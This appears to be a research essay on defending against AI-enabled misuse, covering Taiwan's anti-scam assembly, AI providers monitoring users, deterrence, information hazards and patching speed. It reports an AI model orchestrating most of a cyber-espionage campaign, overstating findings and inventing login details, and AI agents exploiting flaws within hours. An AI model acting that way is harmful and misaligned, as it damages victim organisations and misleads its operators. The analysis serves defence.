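The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly* shows that the group resembled Taiwan's population less closely than the selection method implies. About 88% had a college education or more, and 93% needed a computer or the internet for work, against the organisers' target of 54%. A statistical correction adjusted for age, sex and region but not for education. Older people with little schooling, who may be especially exposed to this sort of fraud, were probably underrepresented.

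The AI in the assembly did clerical work. Stanford University's platform managed speaking time and the order of speakers, encouraged quiet members to talk, screened for abusive language and produced transcripts. No human moderators sat in the groups. Tang has compared the software to a "glorified chess clock", and says that AI also summarized all the discussions on the same day, which usually takes several days. Participants gave the platform 8.1 out of 10 for letting everyone take part equally. Researchers wrote the briefing and the survey questions, and officials and legislators wrote the law. The case shows that software can run such a meeting, but nobody compared it with human moderators, so it is not known whether software does the job better.

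### What the citizens agreed on

The assembly discussed false information and AI in general, and scam advertisements were only one part of that. The table shows how support for some proposals changed.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for the integrity of information | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
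| Large fines for platforms that harm it by misusing AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| Suspend AI systems that break the standards until they are fixed | 90.4% | 83.5% |
| Platforms must disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Nearly everyone wanted tough rules before the discussion, and slightly fewer did afterwards, so the assembly measured an agreement that already existed. Its most useful result may be in the last row, where a proposal that had looked almost as popular as the others lost a third of its supporters after the discussion. An ordinary opinion poll would have given the government reason to go ahead with that proposal.

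The first two rows show the weakness that critics of consensus describe. The assembly's opening question was whether to rely on the platforms or the government. Over 85% agreed that the platforms should bear the main responsibility, and over 86% agreed that the government should. At least 71% must have agreed with both, so the results show strong support for doing something but don't settle who should do it.

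Tang's website describes a more specific outcome, with three measures: labeling unsigned advertisements as probable scams, making platforms liable for losses from deepfakes made without consent, and slowing the connections of services that refuse to comply. Tang says that more than 85% of the participants were happy with this package, that the rest could live with it, and that it therefore became law.

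The ministry's published survey has no question on any of the three. The groups may have raised them in discussion, and there may have been a separate vote that the ministry did not publish. But the published 85% figures are about responsibility and fines in general.

### What was already under way

The anti-fraud programme was almost two years old when the citizens met. The Cabinet issued its first anti-fraud guidelines in July 2022 and an expanded version in May 2023, according to a Ministry of Justice summary. By spring 2024 the government had amended five laws. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management, reports that a 2023 law required platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. The Taipei Times (2023) reported in October that platforms had to remove a fraudulent investment advertisement within 24 hours of a police notice or pay NT$120,000 for each one.

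Tang's remarks from the week of the assembly support the same conclusion. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Global Taiwan Institute*, Tang tells American visitors that identity checks will extend to all advertisements "starting this year", and that platforms are already liable for some losses under the investment-scam law. So two of the three measures Tang later credited to the assembly were in force or planned before it met, at least in a narrower form. Only the third, slowing down connections, may have started at the assembly.

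Tang also told the visitors that the assembly was meant to show which measures people of all parties already wanted, so that the government could ask for a law as soon as possible. This claim is more modest than the later ones and fits the record better.

The Cabinet approved the draft law on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly, and the legislature passed the package on 12 and 16 July. The Ministry of Justice said in its press release on the four laws, *打詐四法三讀，展開打詐新篇章* (2024), that it drafted them to carry out the existing anti-fraud programme. The Ministry of Digital Affairs wrote only that the citizens' views "correspond" to the draft.

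Much of the package had nothing to do with the assembly. It introduced prison terms of up to 12 years for the largest frauds and, according to the Taipei Times (2024), expanded police surveillance powers. None of the assembly's four topics covered surveillance. A government can use a popular deliberation on one subject to help pass a law that does several other things, and citizens who want to prevent this have to compare the final text with what they discussed.

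The assembly may still have made the law pass faster. No party had a majority in the legislature, and Tang says the ministry could show the members a complete set of proposals with support from all sides. The Taipei Times (2024) noted that the bills passed in two months "without much debate", but attributed this to public anger about fraud, which would have existed without the assembly. We can't know how many weeks, if any, the deliberation saved.

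### Which measure reduced the advertisements

In June 2025 the ministry announced that fake celebrity advertisements had fallen by about 97%, from more than 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000. Several things changed over that period, and their effects need to be separated.

The ministry itself credits automated scanning. The Taipei Times reports that the ministry used AI to search for suspicious advertisements and ran an app for the public to report them. The reports led the ministry to about 120,000 advertisements that it judged to be scams. Most of the tips came from 28 people, one of whom sent 4,000. The public did help detect misuse here, but through a reporting tool and a few very persistent volunteers.

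The decline may have started before the new law had much effect. A ministry notice from August 2024, reposted by the Tainan City Government, describes a mailbox that had let public figures report impersonation since late May. Some of the 44 people using it already said the problem was coming under control. According to Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan*, the detailed rules for platforms were not due to take effect until the end of that year.

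The effect of advertiser verification is the best measured, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested it. Internal documents that Reuters obtained show that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in the places that required it. A 29% cut would have reduced Taiwan's fake celebrity advertisements from 30,000 a week to about 21,000, and something else would have had to remove 95% of the rest. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the two figures count different things, but verification alone can't plausibly explain the whole fall.

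The threat of fines explains why Meta verified anyone at all. The 2023 law had produced little, and the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【易生誤解】網傳影片「臉書推動實名制,6月可能無法使用了」?* (2024) records that Facebook missed a June 2024 target for identity checks and asked for more time. The government then threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff had estimated that the company earned about $342 million a year in Taiwan from advertisements that broke its rules on fraud and banned products. Fines for some 1,900 unverified scam advertisements would have equalled a year of this income. The staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to comply.

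The threat of penalties had more effect than the penalties themselves. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta a total of about $590,000 for four violations. *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules* (Shan, 2024) describes a separate rule that allows fines of up to NT$25 million (about $780,000) for missing the 24-hour deadline.

DKI APCSS (2026), an American defence department institute that studies Asian security, credits the improvement to cooperation between agencies, clear laws, contact with companies and automated detection. Its detailed account does not mention the assembly. The most defensible reading is that scanning and the threat of ruinous fines caused most of the improvement, and that the government already wanted such powers and the assembly helped it get them with little resistance.

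### Has Taiwan solved the problem?

Tang has called deepfake investment scams "all but solved in Taiwan" and has also said there were "no deepfake scams anymore on social media". Official figures support a large fall in scam advertisements. The ministry told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96% and those impersonating people by 94%.

Police found many scam advertisements in the same period. In July 2024, the National Police Agency complained in *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024) that advertisements similar to those it had reported kept reappearing. In the first five months of 2025, the Criminal Investigation Bureau took down more than 63,000 advertisements, or roughly 2,900 a week. DKI APCSS reports that officials in Taipei City alone found 1,623 fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms in May 2025, and that Meta missed the 24-hour deadline for 77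 of them.

Scammers have kept trying since. In September 2026 the Ministry of Digital Affairs described criminals who mass-produce material with AI and keep switching accounts. It reported that Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. In 2025, according to DKI APCSS, Meta had put its removals since 2024 at 1.6 million. If the company counted the same way both times, most of the removals came in the last year or so, which would mean better filters, more attempts or both.

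Part of the disagreement is about what to count. If the filters work, users may rarely see fraudulent advertisements even as attempts multiply. Fraudsters can also reach people without advertising. In its plans for 2026, the ministry asks platforms for warnings in private messages and friend requests, which suggests it expects fraud there. In February 2026, police in Taipei arrested six people over a fake online romance that had cost one woman $225,000. The Cabinet was still asking for harsher punishments in November 2025, as Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves bill setting harsher penalties for fraud* (2025) reports.

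The official counts may miss advertisements that avoid the usual keywords and famous faces, because the ministry counts only what its scanner and informants find. The starting figure also varies by source. DKI APCSS reports a fall from 77,000 scam advertisements a week to below 900, while the ministry's announcement started from 30,000 fake celebrity advertisements.

Meta has also learned to influence such counts. In Japan, its staff worked out which terms regulators searched for in its public ad library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams that came up. Meta says this also removes the scam ads from its platforms, which is true of the ones it finds. But a regulator who judges the whole platform by those searches will underestimate how many scams remain. Meta later used the tactic in other countries. Taiwan is not among those named in the reporting, and its regulators have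 sources besides the library.

Money lost would be a better measure than advertisements seen, but the figures for it are unreliable. DKI APCSS reports that losses from online scams halved in the first year of the anti-fraud initiative, a fall of nearly $700 million a month. But it also puts total losses for 2024 at $7.4 billion, or about $617 million a month. Losses can't fall by more than their total, so either the two figures were counted differently or one of them is wrong.

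### Where the advertisements went

Some of the harm moved abroad. An advertiser on Meta's platforms can target several countries at once. When the new rules stopped an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, Meta's system showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries it targeted. According to a March 2025 document, the revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and the same would apply to the harm.

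Suppose a fraudster pays to show a fake investment offer 100,000 times across five countries, 20,000 times in each. If Taiwan blocks the ad and the system still spends the whole budget, it shows the ad 25,000 times in each of the other four, and the worldwide total stays the same. Meta's documents don't give the share of blocked ads that moved to other countries, but they show that the company recovered much of the lost revenue this way.

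Displacement normally requires a criminal to notice a defence and look for a weaker target, but here the advertising software did this automatically. Taiwan's 94% therefore measures how well Taiwan protected its own people, and the reduction in fraud worldwide must be smaller.

Universal verification would close this gap, and Meta's staff recognised that anything less would mostly move the scams elsewhere. They thought the company could introduce it in any country within six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion worldwide, plus up to 4.8% of revenue. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where the law required it. Meta's spokesman told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet", and that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year.

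Displacing scams could eventually spread the rules, because countries that received the diverted scams were likely to crack down too, according to briefing notes for Meta's chief executive. In late 2024 the company considered voluntarily verifying all advertisers before they did, but its leaders dropped the plan. In the meantime, 447 Taiwanese citizens can help shift fraud onto people in countries that took no part in the discussion.

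### When a government doesn't like the answer

Taiwan's assembly supported what its government already intended to do, so it is a poor test of how much power such an assembly has. France provides a harder test. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron convened 150 randomly chosen citizens to propose climate policies, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". They delivered 149 in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways, and the government and parliament later weakened or dropped many more. When the citizens met again in early 2021, they rated the government's treatment of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

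No software would have changed that outcome. The French citizens had reached agreement and explained it clearly, but they had no power to make the government act. A mini-public on misuse would be in the same position if it recommended something that a ministry or a large company opposed. Sponsors can reduce the risk by committing in advance to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, though a government can break that promise too.

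### What deliberation adds against misuse

Deliberation is most useful where the obstacle is political. Taiwan's officials knew how the scams worked and which rules might stop them, but they wanted evidence that voters of every party would accept those rules. The assembly provided some of that evidence, and also showed which popular idea people would abandon on reflection. Participants' trust in the ministry rose by about nine percentage points. That may help if the government later needs people to believe a warning, but only a few hundred of Taiwan's 23 million people took part.

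It also gave the government a record of citizens' views to present to the companies. On 17 April the Ministry of Digital Affairs met Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss those views. Meta and OpenAI preliminarily agreed to submit their language models to Taiwan's new testing centre. This required little of them, and their later conduct on advertising suggests that companies respond less to public opinion than to fines.

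A deliberation can't find an attacker. The citizens discussed scams that the police had been cataloguing for years, and they could not have discussed a method that nobody had noticed. This severely limits what deliberation can do about direct attacks. An assembly could decide whether companies that make DNA should screen their orders, who should pay for the screening and how long the companies may keep customers' records. But it could not publicly examine which dangerous orders current screening misses, because the answer would help attackers. The organisers would have to leave such details to a few specialists with security clearance, and the citizens would have to trust them.

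Deliberation also cannot respond within hours. Taiwan moved quickly by the standards of politics, yet its assembly met more than six weeks after the expert meeting that prepared it. The law passed almost four months later, and the detailed rules applied several months after that. By then, on AISI's older estimates, open-weight models could nearly have caught up with the closed models available when the citizens met.

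People can deliberate beforehand about who may act quickly, and within what limits. Under Taiwan's 24-hour takedown rule, for example, nobody has to hold a debate when a new scam appears. In the waterworks example, residents could agree in a calm month that the engineer on duty may close the mains on a single confirmed reading, and that the town will compensate businesses if the alarm is false. On the Friday night, the engineer would not have to wait for an official to weigh the complaints.

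## Detecting and deterring attacks prepared in private

An engineer with the authority to close the mains still needs to know that an intruder has access to the control system. Fact-checkers, forecasters and citizens' assemblies can't warn her, because a careful intruder publishes nothing for them to read. The people who see part of the preparation are mostly those the attacker needs something from, such as help from an AI model, a piece of DNA or a way into a network. Others live or work with the attacker.

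### Who sees the preparation, and when

A company that runs its own AI model may see an attack being prepared while the attacker is still learning or writing code. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who are planning violence. Automated systems scan what users write and do. Trained staff then read any flagged conversation together with the user's earlier activity, because a message that looks harmless alone can belong to a worrying pattern. They can dismiss the flag, close the account or send the case for a deeper investigation. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

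In hacking, much of the activity the provider sees comes early in an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed the 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop attack tools, and only 6.5% (54 accounts) had used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 accounts scored almost ten points above the average on a 100-point risk scale.

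The share of accounts rated at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. These figures cover only the attackers Anthropic caught, so they don't show how many it missed. Anthropic also picked accounts it knew enough about to classify, and Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. There is even less public evidence in biology. According to WDBO, Anthropic said it blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, but a blocked request doesn't show that the person could have made such a weapon.

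Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and many also check who the customer is. They probably see an attacker later than an AI company would, but still weeks or months before an attack, and they can refuse the order. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his colleagues reported in Science on whether screening programs could recognise dangerous computer-designed proteins. After an update, the programs flagged on average about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team never made the proteins, so it relied on predictions of which ones would work. The test also didn't cover suppliers that don't screen their orders.

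A target's own security staff usually see an intruder only after the attack has begun. The security company Mandiant reported in 2025 that intruders in the break-ins it had investigated the year before went unnoticed for a median of 11 days. In 57% of cases, the victim first learned of the break-in from someone else, sometimes through the attacker's ransom note. These break-ins were serious enough to be investigated, so they may not be typical. Still, 11 days is much longer than the roughly three hours one ShinyHunters affiliate needed to take over a victim's cloud systems.

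Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak before the first diagnosis, but only after people are infected. Researchers in Texas found measles virus in sewage collected on 7 January 2025 from a Houston treatment plant that serves about 218,000 people. Health officials reported two cases in the same area ten days later. If infections double every three days, there are about a tenth as many when a response starts ten days sooner. Laboratory work would have taken up part of those ten days, though, and a new virus is harder to pick out from everything else in sewage than a familiar one like measles.

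Families, classmates and colleagues may notice signs of a planned attack months ahead. In a 2025 paper in Pediatrics, Elyse Thulin and colleagues studied about 18,000 tips sent over four years to an anonymous reporting system in North Carolina's schools. About a tenth mentioned a firearm, and the programme credits tips with preventing six planned school attacks. Nobody can be sure that all six would have gone ahead. A school also has hundreds of people who might overhear a plan, whereas someone working alone on a pathogen may have almost nobody around them.

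### A campaign that an AI company noticed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a detection in unusual detail. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The same monitoring would have covered requests from a criminal group without state backing.

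People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the work in between. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and giving approval. At its peak the system carried out several operations a second, faster than anyone could by hand.

According to Anthropic, the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. The group used 30 hacking techniques, but a simple count of techniques would not have singled it out, since Guru and colleagues found dozens of medium-risk accounts with similar profiles.

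Anthropic's monitoring detected the operation, but by the time the company understood it, the group had broken into a handful of the organisations. Over the ten days it spent mapping the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign in November, about two months after it was detected.

Banning an account doesn't remove an intruder from a network. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, which may not have needed Claude to continue. Each victim still had to find the intruders and shut them out. Anthropic sees only what happens on its own models, so it could not know whether the group continued with another developer's.

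Claude's unreliability slowed the attackers. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. This unreliability may not help defenders for long, because models have since become much better at hacking.

### An account banned eight months before a shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school.

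OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of the company, gave its version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. An automated system flagged the account, and staff then reviewed it, partly to decide whether to tell the police. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral, so OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities.

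She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users had missed. The company discovered the account only after her name became public, and has promised to improve the system.

The company has since changed its criteria. Staff can now treat a threat as imminent even if the user hasn't discussed a target, a method and a time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it found the account today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

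The evidence doesn't establish that a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting. The police already knew her. DW reports that officers had visited the home several times after mental health calls and had sometimes taken her to hospital for assessment. They had also seized guns from the home and later returned them, but Global News (2026) reports a police statement that officers had never previously seized the two guns believed to have been used in the shooting.

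A referral could still have mattered, because it would have given the police information they could not get from visits to the house. How much it would have added should soon become clearer. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence, and on 3 December a judge in California ordered the release of most of the chat logs on 8 December. Conversations about weapons and explosives will stay sealed for now. The province had tried to get the chat history directly from OpenAI, which refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

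In the espionage case, the company that noticed the misuse could at least stop the attackers from using its model. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the conversations, but only the police, who did not have them, could visit, search or detain anyone. OpenAI's detector had caught the first account, so a better detector would not have changed the decision in June, though it might have found the second account before the shooting.

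### Where to set the threshold

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report a user. A hypothetical example shows why choosing one is hard. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning an attack. If an automated system catches 45 of the 50 but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users, it raises about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its flags are correct.

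Human reviewers can improve on this a great deal. The table compares a strict review with a looser one.

| | Real attackers reported | Other people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict review | 36 | 100 | 26% |
| Looser review | 42 | 500 | 8% |

The looser review finds six more attackers and sends the police to 400 more people who weren't planning anything. Most of us would accept that if it reliably saved six towns. But the police would have four times as many reports to work through, and might give each one less attention. Some troubled people would also stop confiding in a chatbot that might have steered them towards help.

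Nobody outside the companies can replace the invented numbers with real ones. OpenAI reports that governments made ten emergency requests for data between July and December 2025, and that it disclosed data in response to one. Those figures don't include warnings the company gave, and *Our commitment to community safety* doesn't give the number of users OpenAI has referred to the police. Until companies publish that number and police report what came of the referrals, we can't tell whether the new criteria are better or only looser.

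### Where the public still matters

The public sees few of these signals, but several of the defences work only if ordinary people help. Reporting by bystanders is the clearest case. A parent or colleague has to recognise that something is wrong, know whom to tell, and expect a proportionate response. A mother who thinks a call will bring armed officers to her door may decide to wait.

Somebody also has to recognise an outbreak. In early October 2001, a Florida doctor, Larry Bush, examined a very ill patient's spinal fluid and suspected anthrax, which laboratory tests confirmed within two days. The first anthrax letters had been posted about two weeks earlier, and several people in New York and New Jersey already had skin anthrax that their doctors had not identified. After the Florida case became public, other doctors knew what to look for, so public information sped up detection, though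 it played no part in the first diagnosis.

After that, the response depends on whether people follow official advice. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others, and anyone who follows the advice prevents 80% of the infections they would otherwise cause. The outbreak shrinks only if more than three-quarters of people comply, since 2.5 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.75) = 1. If a rumour persuades a third of the population to ignore the advice, the outbreak keeps growing. An attack prepared entirely in private now produces public claims, so tools for checking and correcting claims become useful again. These tools have days or weeks to work in an epidemic, which suits them much better than the hours before a vote.

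Voters also decide, indirectly, whether the specialists are funded. In 2025 the American government proposed cutting the budget for its national wastewater monitoring from about $125 million a year to about $25 million. A monitoring system that finds nothing unusual for ten years is easy to cut, and the forecasts and assemblies discussed earlier could help defend its funding.

### Making attacks fail and making attackers pay

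Stopping an attack is different from persuading someone not to try. In 1961 the political scientist Glenn Snyder separated two ways of doing the persuading. Deterrence by denial makes an attacker expect to fail, and deterrence by punishment makes him expect to suffer for it afterwards. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will go ahead if

p × B > C + q × S

Here p is the attacker's chance of success, B is what success is worth to him, C is what he gives up to try, q is the chance that someone identifies and punishes him, and S is how bad the punishment would be. Denial lowers p or raises C, while the deterrent effect of punishment depends on q and S.

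AI lowers C, which weakens denial wherever attempts are cheap. Suppose one scam message in 1,000 earns $1,000, so the average message earns a dollar. A filter that blocks 95% of messages cuts that average to five cents. If the fraudster pays someone 20 cents to write each message, he now loses money and has a reason to stop. If an AI writes each message for one cent, he still profits, and his best response to the filter may be to send more.

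Making a virus still takes months of skilled work, so the prospect of failure should discourage people more than it does for attacks that take less effort. Someone who expects suppliers to refuse their DNA order may never start. That is a reason to think DNA screening deters people as well as blocking them, though nobody has measured how many it deters.

Among forms of deterrence, better public sensemaking would be most likely to strengthen punishment by exposure, and Forethought's researchers expected much of the benefit to come from this. Exposure has a discouraging record against influence operations. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024, and the surge in the network's pages that DFRLab found in Common Crawl came later. Researchers exposed Doppelganger, a Russian operation that cloned the websites of European newspapers,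 in September 2022, and the European Union imposed sanctions over it in July 2023. It was still running when the United States seized 32 of its web domains in September 2024.

Both operations served a government that protects the people involved, so they may be the hardest to deter. We also hear less about operations that gave up, because nobody has much reason to write about them again. A commercial agency such as LKM should be easier to deter, because it has clients to lose and is based in a country whose courts can act against it. But this argument is based on its incentives, and there isn't yet evidence that exposure stopped it.

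Exposing a method hasn't kept other hackers from using it either. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that the method it had revealed in the espionage case had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. These attackers may well have arrived at it without reading about the case.

The threat of punishment does little to deter someone who expects to die. In a 2021 article in JAMA Network Open, Jillian Peterson and colleagues examined 133 school shootings and attempted shootings in the United States between 1980 and 2019. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the death rate was 2.8 times as high where an armed guard was present. They note that many school shooters are suicidal, so an armed guard may not deter them. The data can't show how many people a guard deterred from trying, and schools that expect trouble may be more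 likely to hire one. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the prospect of being shot deters such attackers.

Other attackers expect nobody to find them. The anthrax letters killed five people, and the FBI took almost seven years to identify the man it held responsible, Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army laboratory. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific review later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. An attacker who knows this history could reasonably put q close to zero.

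Denial can still influence both kinds of attacker as long as they care about succeeding. Someone willing to die may still not want to spend a year on a weapon that probably won't work. Deterring the rare people who want a catastrophe therefore has to depend mostly on screening, secure systems and fast medical responses, and only a little on the threat of being found out.

### When a warning informs the attacker

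Those defences need money and political support, and the obvious way to win both is to tell people about the danger. But some of those people may be attackers, so raising public awareness could do harm, which is a more serious objection than its slowness.

In 2011, Bostrom named this problem an "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguished several types, including data hazards, which come from specific facts such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, and idea hazards, which a general idea can create even without details. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because a would-be attacker has far more facts available than he can investigate, and he can learn from a warning which ones are worth his time.

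In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy they were to make. A Wall Street Journal reporter found the memo on a computer in Kabul after the Taliban fell. Al-Qaeda went on to recruit trained scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but no biological attack followed.

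So the warnings seem to have given the group an ambition but not the ability to carry it out. AI could make such groups more dangerous if it supplies the missing skill. It did not do so for novices in the one large laboratory trial, but that trial used models from mid-2025.

Whether a warning is worth giving depends on what defenders can do with it. For rare attacks, the overall risk is roughly the number of people who try multiplied by each person's chance of success. If a warning leads 20% more people to try, but also gets defenders to halve the chance of success, the risk falls by 40%. If defenders can do nothing, the same warning raises the risk by 20%.

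Two decisions about cryptography in 2026 follow this logic. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

In December the companies were more guarded about a more dangerous set of findings. Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They are also adding safeguards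 to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They did publish the remedy, which is to switch to the new post-quantum standards. These standards are designed to resist quantum computers and rest on different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic are moving their own systems to them by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

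The statement leaves out the data but still alerts attackers that there is something to find. Withholding the evidence also makes it hard for everyone else to judge the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, and the American authorities broadly agree, but outsiders have to take their word for it.

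Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts this kind of caution about disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that people have reason to trust a cipher only after many experts have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If the American companies stopped looking, the weaknesses would still exist, and someone else might find them first. Goldwasser has a commercial stake in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

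The argument is strong for cryptography, where a replacement was ready and the owners of most systems can install it. It is weaker for biology, because learning how a pathogen could be made more dangerous doesn't produce a vaccine, and even a good vaccine takes months to reach most people. Research that tests a defence is easier to justify. Wittmann's team told the makers of screening software about its results first, published after an update was available, and left the most sensitive data with an organisation that controls access to them.

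Some warnings contain nothing an attacker could use. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) covers an open letter from August in which more than 100 companies said that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and that those at risk included hospitals and water treatment plants. Extortionists had already attacked hospitals, so they learned little from the letter, while thousands of organisations needed to hear it. By contrast, a public warning about a newly discovered gap in DNA screening could help attackers, and the limited number of suppliers who can close the gap can hear about it privately.

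## Comparing the speed of defence and misuse

The hospitals that read August's open letter still had to secure their computers before somebody attacked them. Defenders are ahead if they can notice a threat, check it, decide what to do and act in less time than an attacker takes to go from having the means to do harm to doing it.

A tool usually shortens only one stage of the defence. If noticing takes five days, checking two, deciding two and acting one, an AI that checks instantly cuts the total from ten days to eight. Defenders may also start long after the attackers. Growing a virus may take months, but if nobody sees the preparation, the defence starts only when people fall ill.

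| Misuse | Attacker's pace | Time to notice | Time to check, decide and act | Defender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood on X | Half of a typical post's views come within 80 minutes | About 3 hours | About 6 hours | About 9 hours (estimate) |
| Scam wave (invented figures) | 2 days to replace a blocked scam | 5 days | 5 days | 10 days |
| Published software flaw | First break-in 4 days after disclosure, in one 2026 campaign | Varies | 9 days (median) | More than 9 days |
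| Pathogen that spreads between people (COVID-19 in Wuhan) | Infections double every 2.3 to 7.4 days | About 3 weeks | 23 days | About 6 weeks |

X's notes take about nine hours to appear, by a rough estimate, though the Institute for Strategic Dialogue measured a median of more than 15. If a note cuts later reposts by 46%, it must appear within about 70 minutes to prevent a quarter of all reposts of an ordinary viral post. That is about eight times as fast as the nine-hour estimate.

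How well defenders can contain a scam wave depends on how quickly the fraudster can replace what they block. If defenders take T days to block a scam and the fraudster takes r days to launch the next one, a scam is running for T / (T + r) of the time. If blocking takes ten days and relaunching takes two, that share is 83%. Cutting the blocking time to one day would lower it to 33%, though a rule like Taiwan's 24-hour takedown covers only the last stage of blocking. If AI then lets the fraudster relaunch in three hours, the share rises to 89%.

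### Software flaws

On 31 August 2026, one operator directed a few hundred AI agents, running on a cheap open-weight model, at print-management software that schools and offices use worldwide. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, relays the security company GreyNoise's account of the attack. The agents started from nothing, wrote attack code for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and broke into their first victim in less than four hours. When the main campaign began the next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 395 victims in 48 countries, half of them schools.

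*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. A school that met the three-day timeline would have been safe with a day to spare, if a fix was released when the flaw was disclosed.

Most organisations are slower. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records that the security company Qualys supplied for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to fixing it held steady at nine days. But in 2025, 35% of the flaws that CISA lists as already under attack were still open 28 days after listing, up from 27% the year before. The number of affected machines and programs had grown by 78%, so defenders fell behind even though they fixed more than ever. Abbasi concludes that only automated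 fixing can close the gap. Qualys sells such automation, but its figures show that the existing process isn't keeping up.

Estimates of the attacker's time vary enormously:

- Google's researchers put the average time from disclosure to exploitation at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports. A negative figure means that attacks typically came first.
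- Garrity, whose company VulnCheck tracks exploited flaws, found a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.
- Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days, down from 8.5, until a flaw joined CISA's list. The mean fell from 61 days to 28.5.

The three companies count different flaws. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can pull an average below zero, while Garrity's median includes old flaws that nobody attacked until long after publication. All three measures have fallen, so the downward trend is more certain than the current level.

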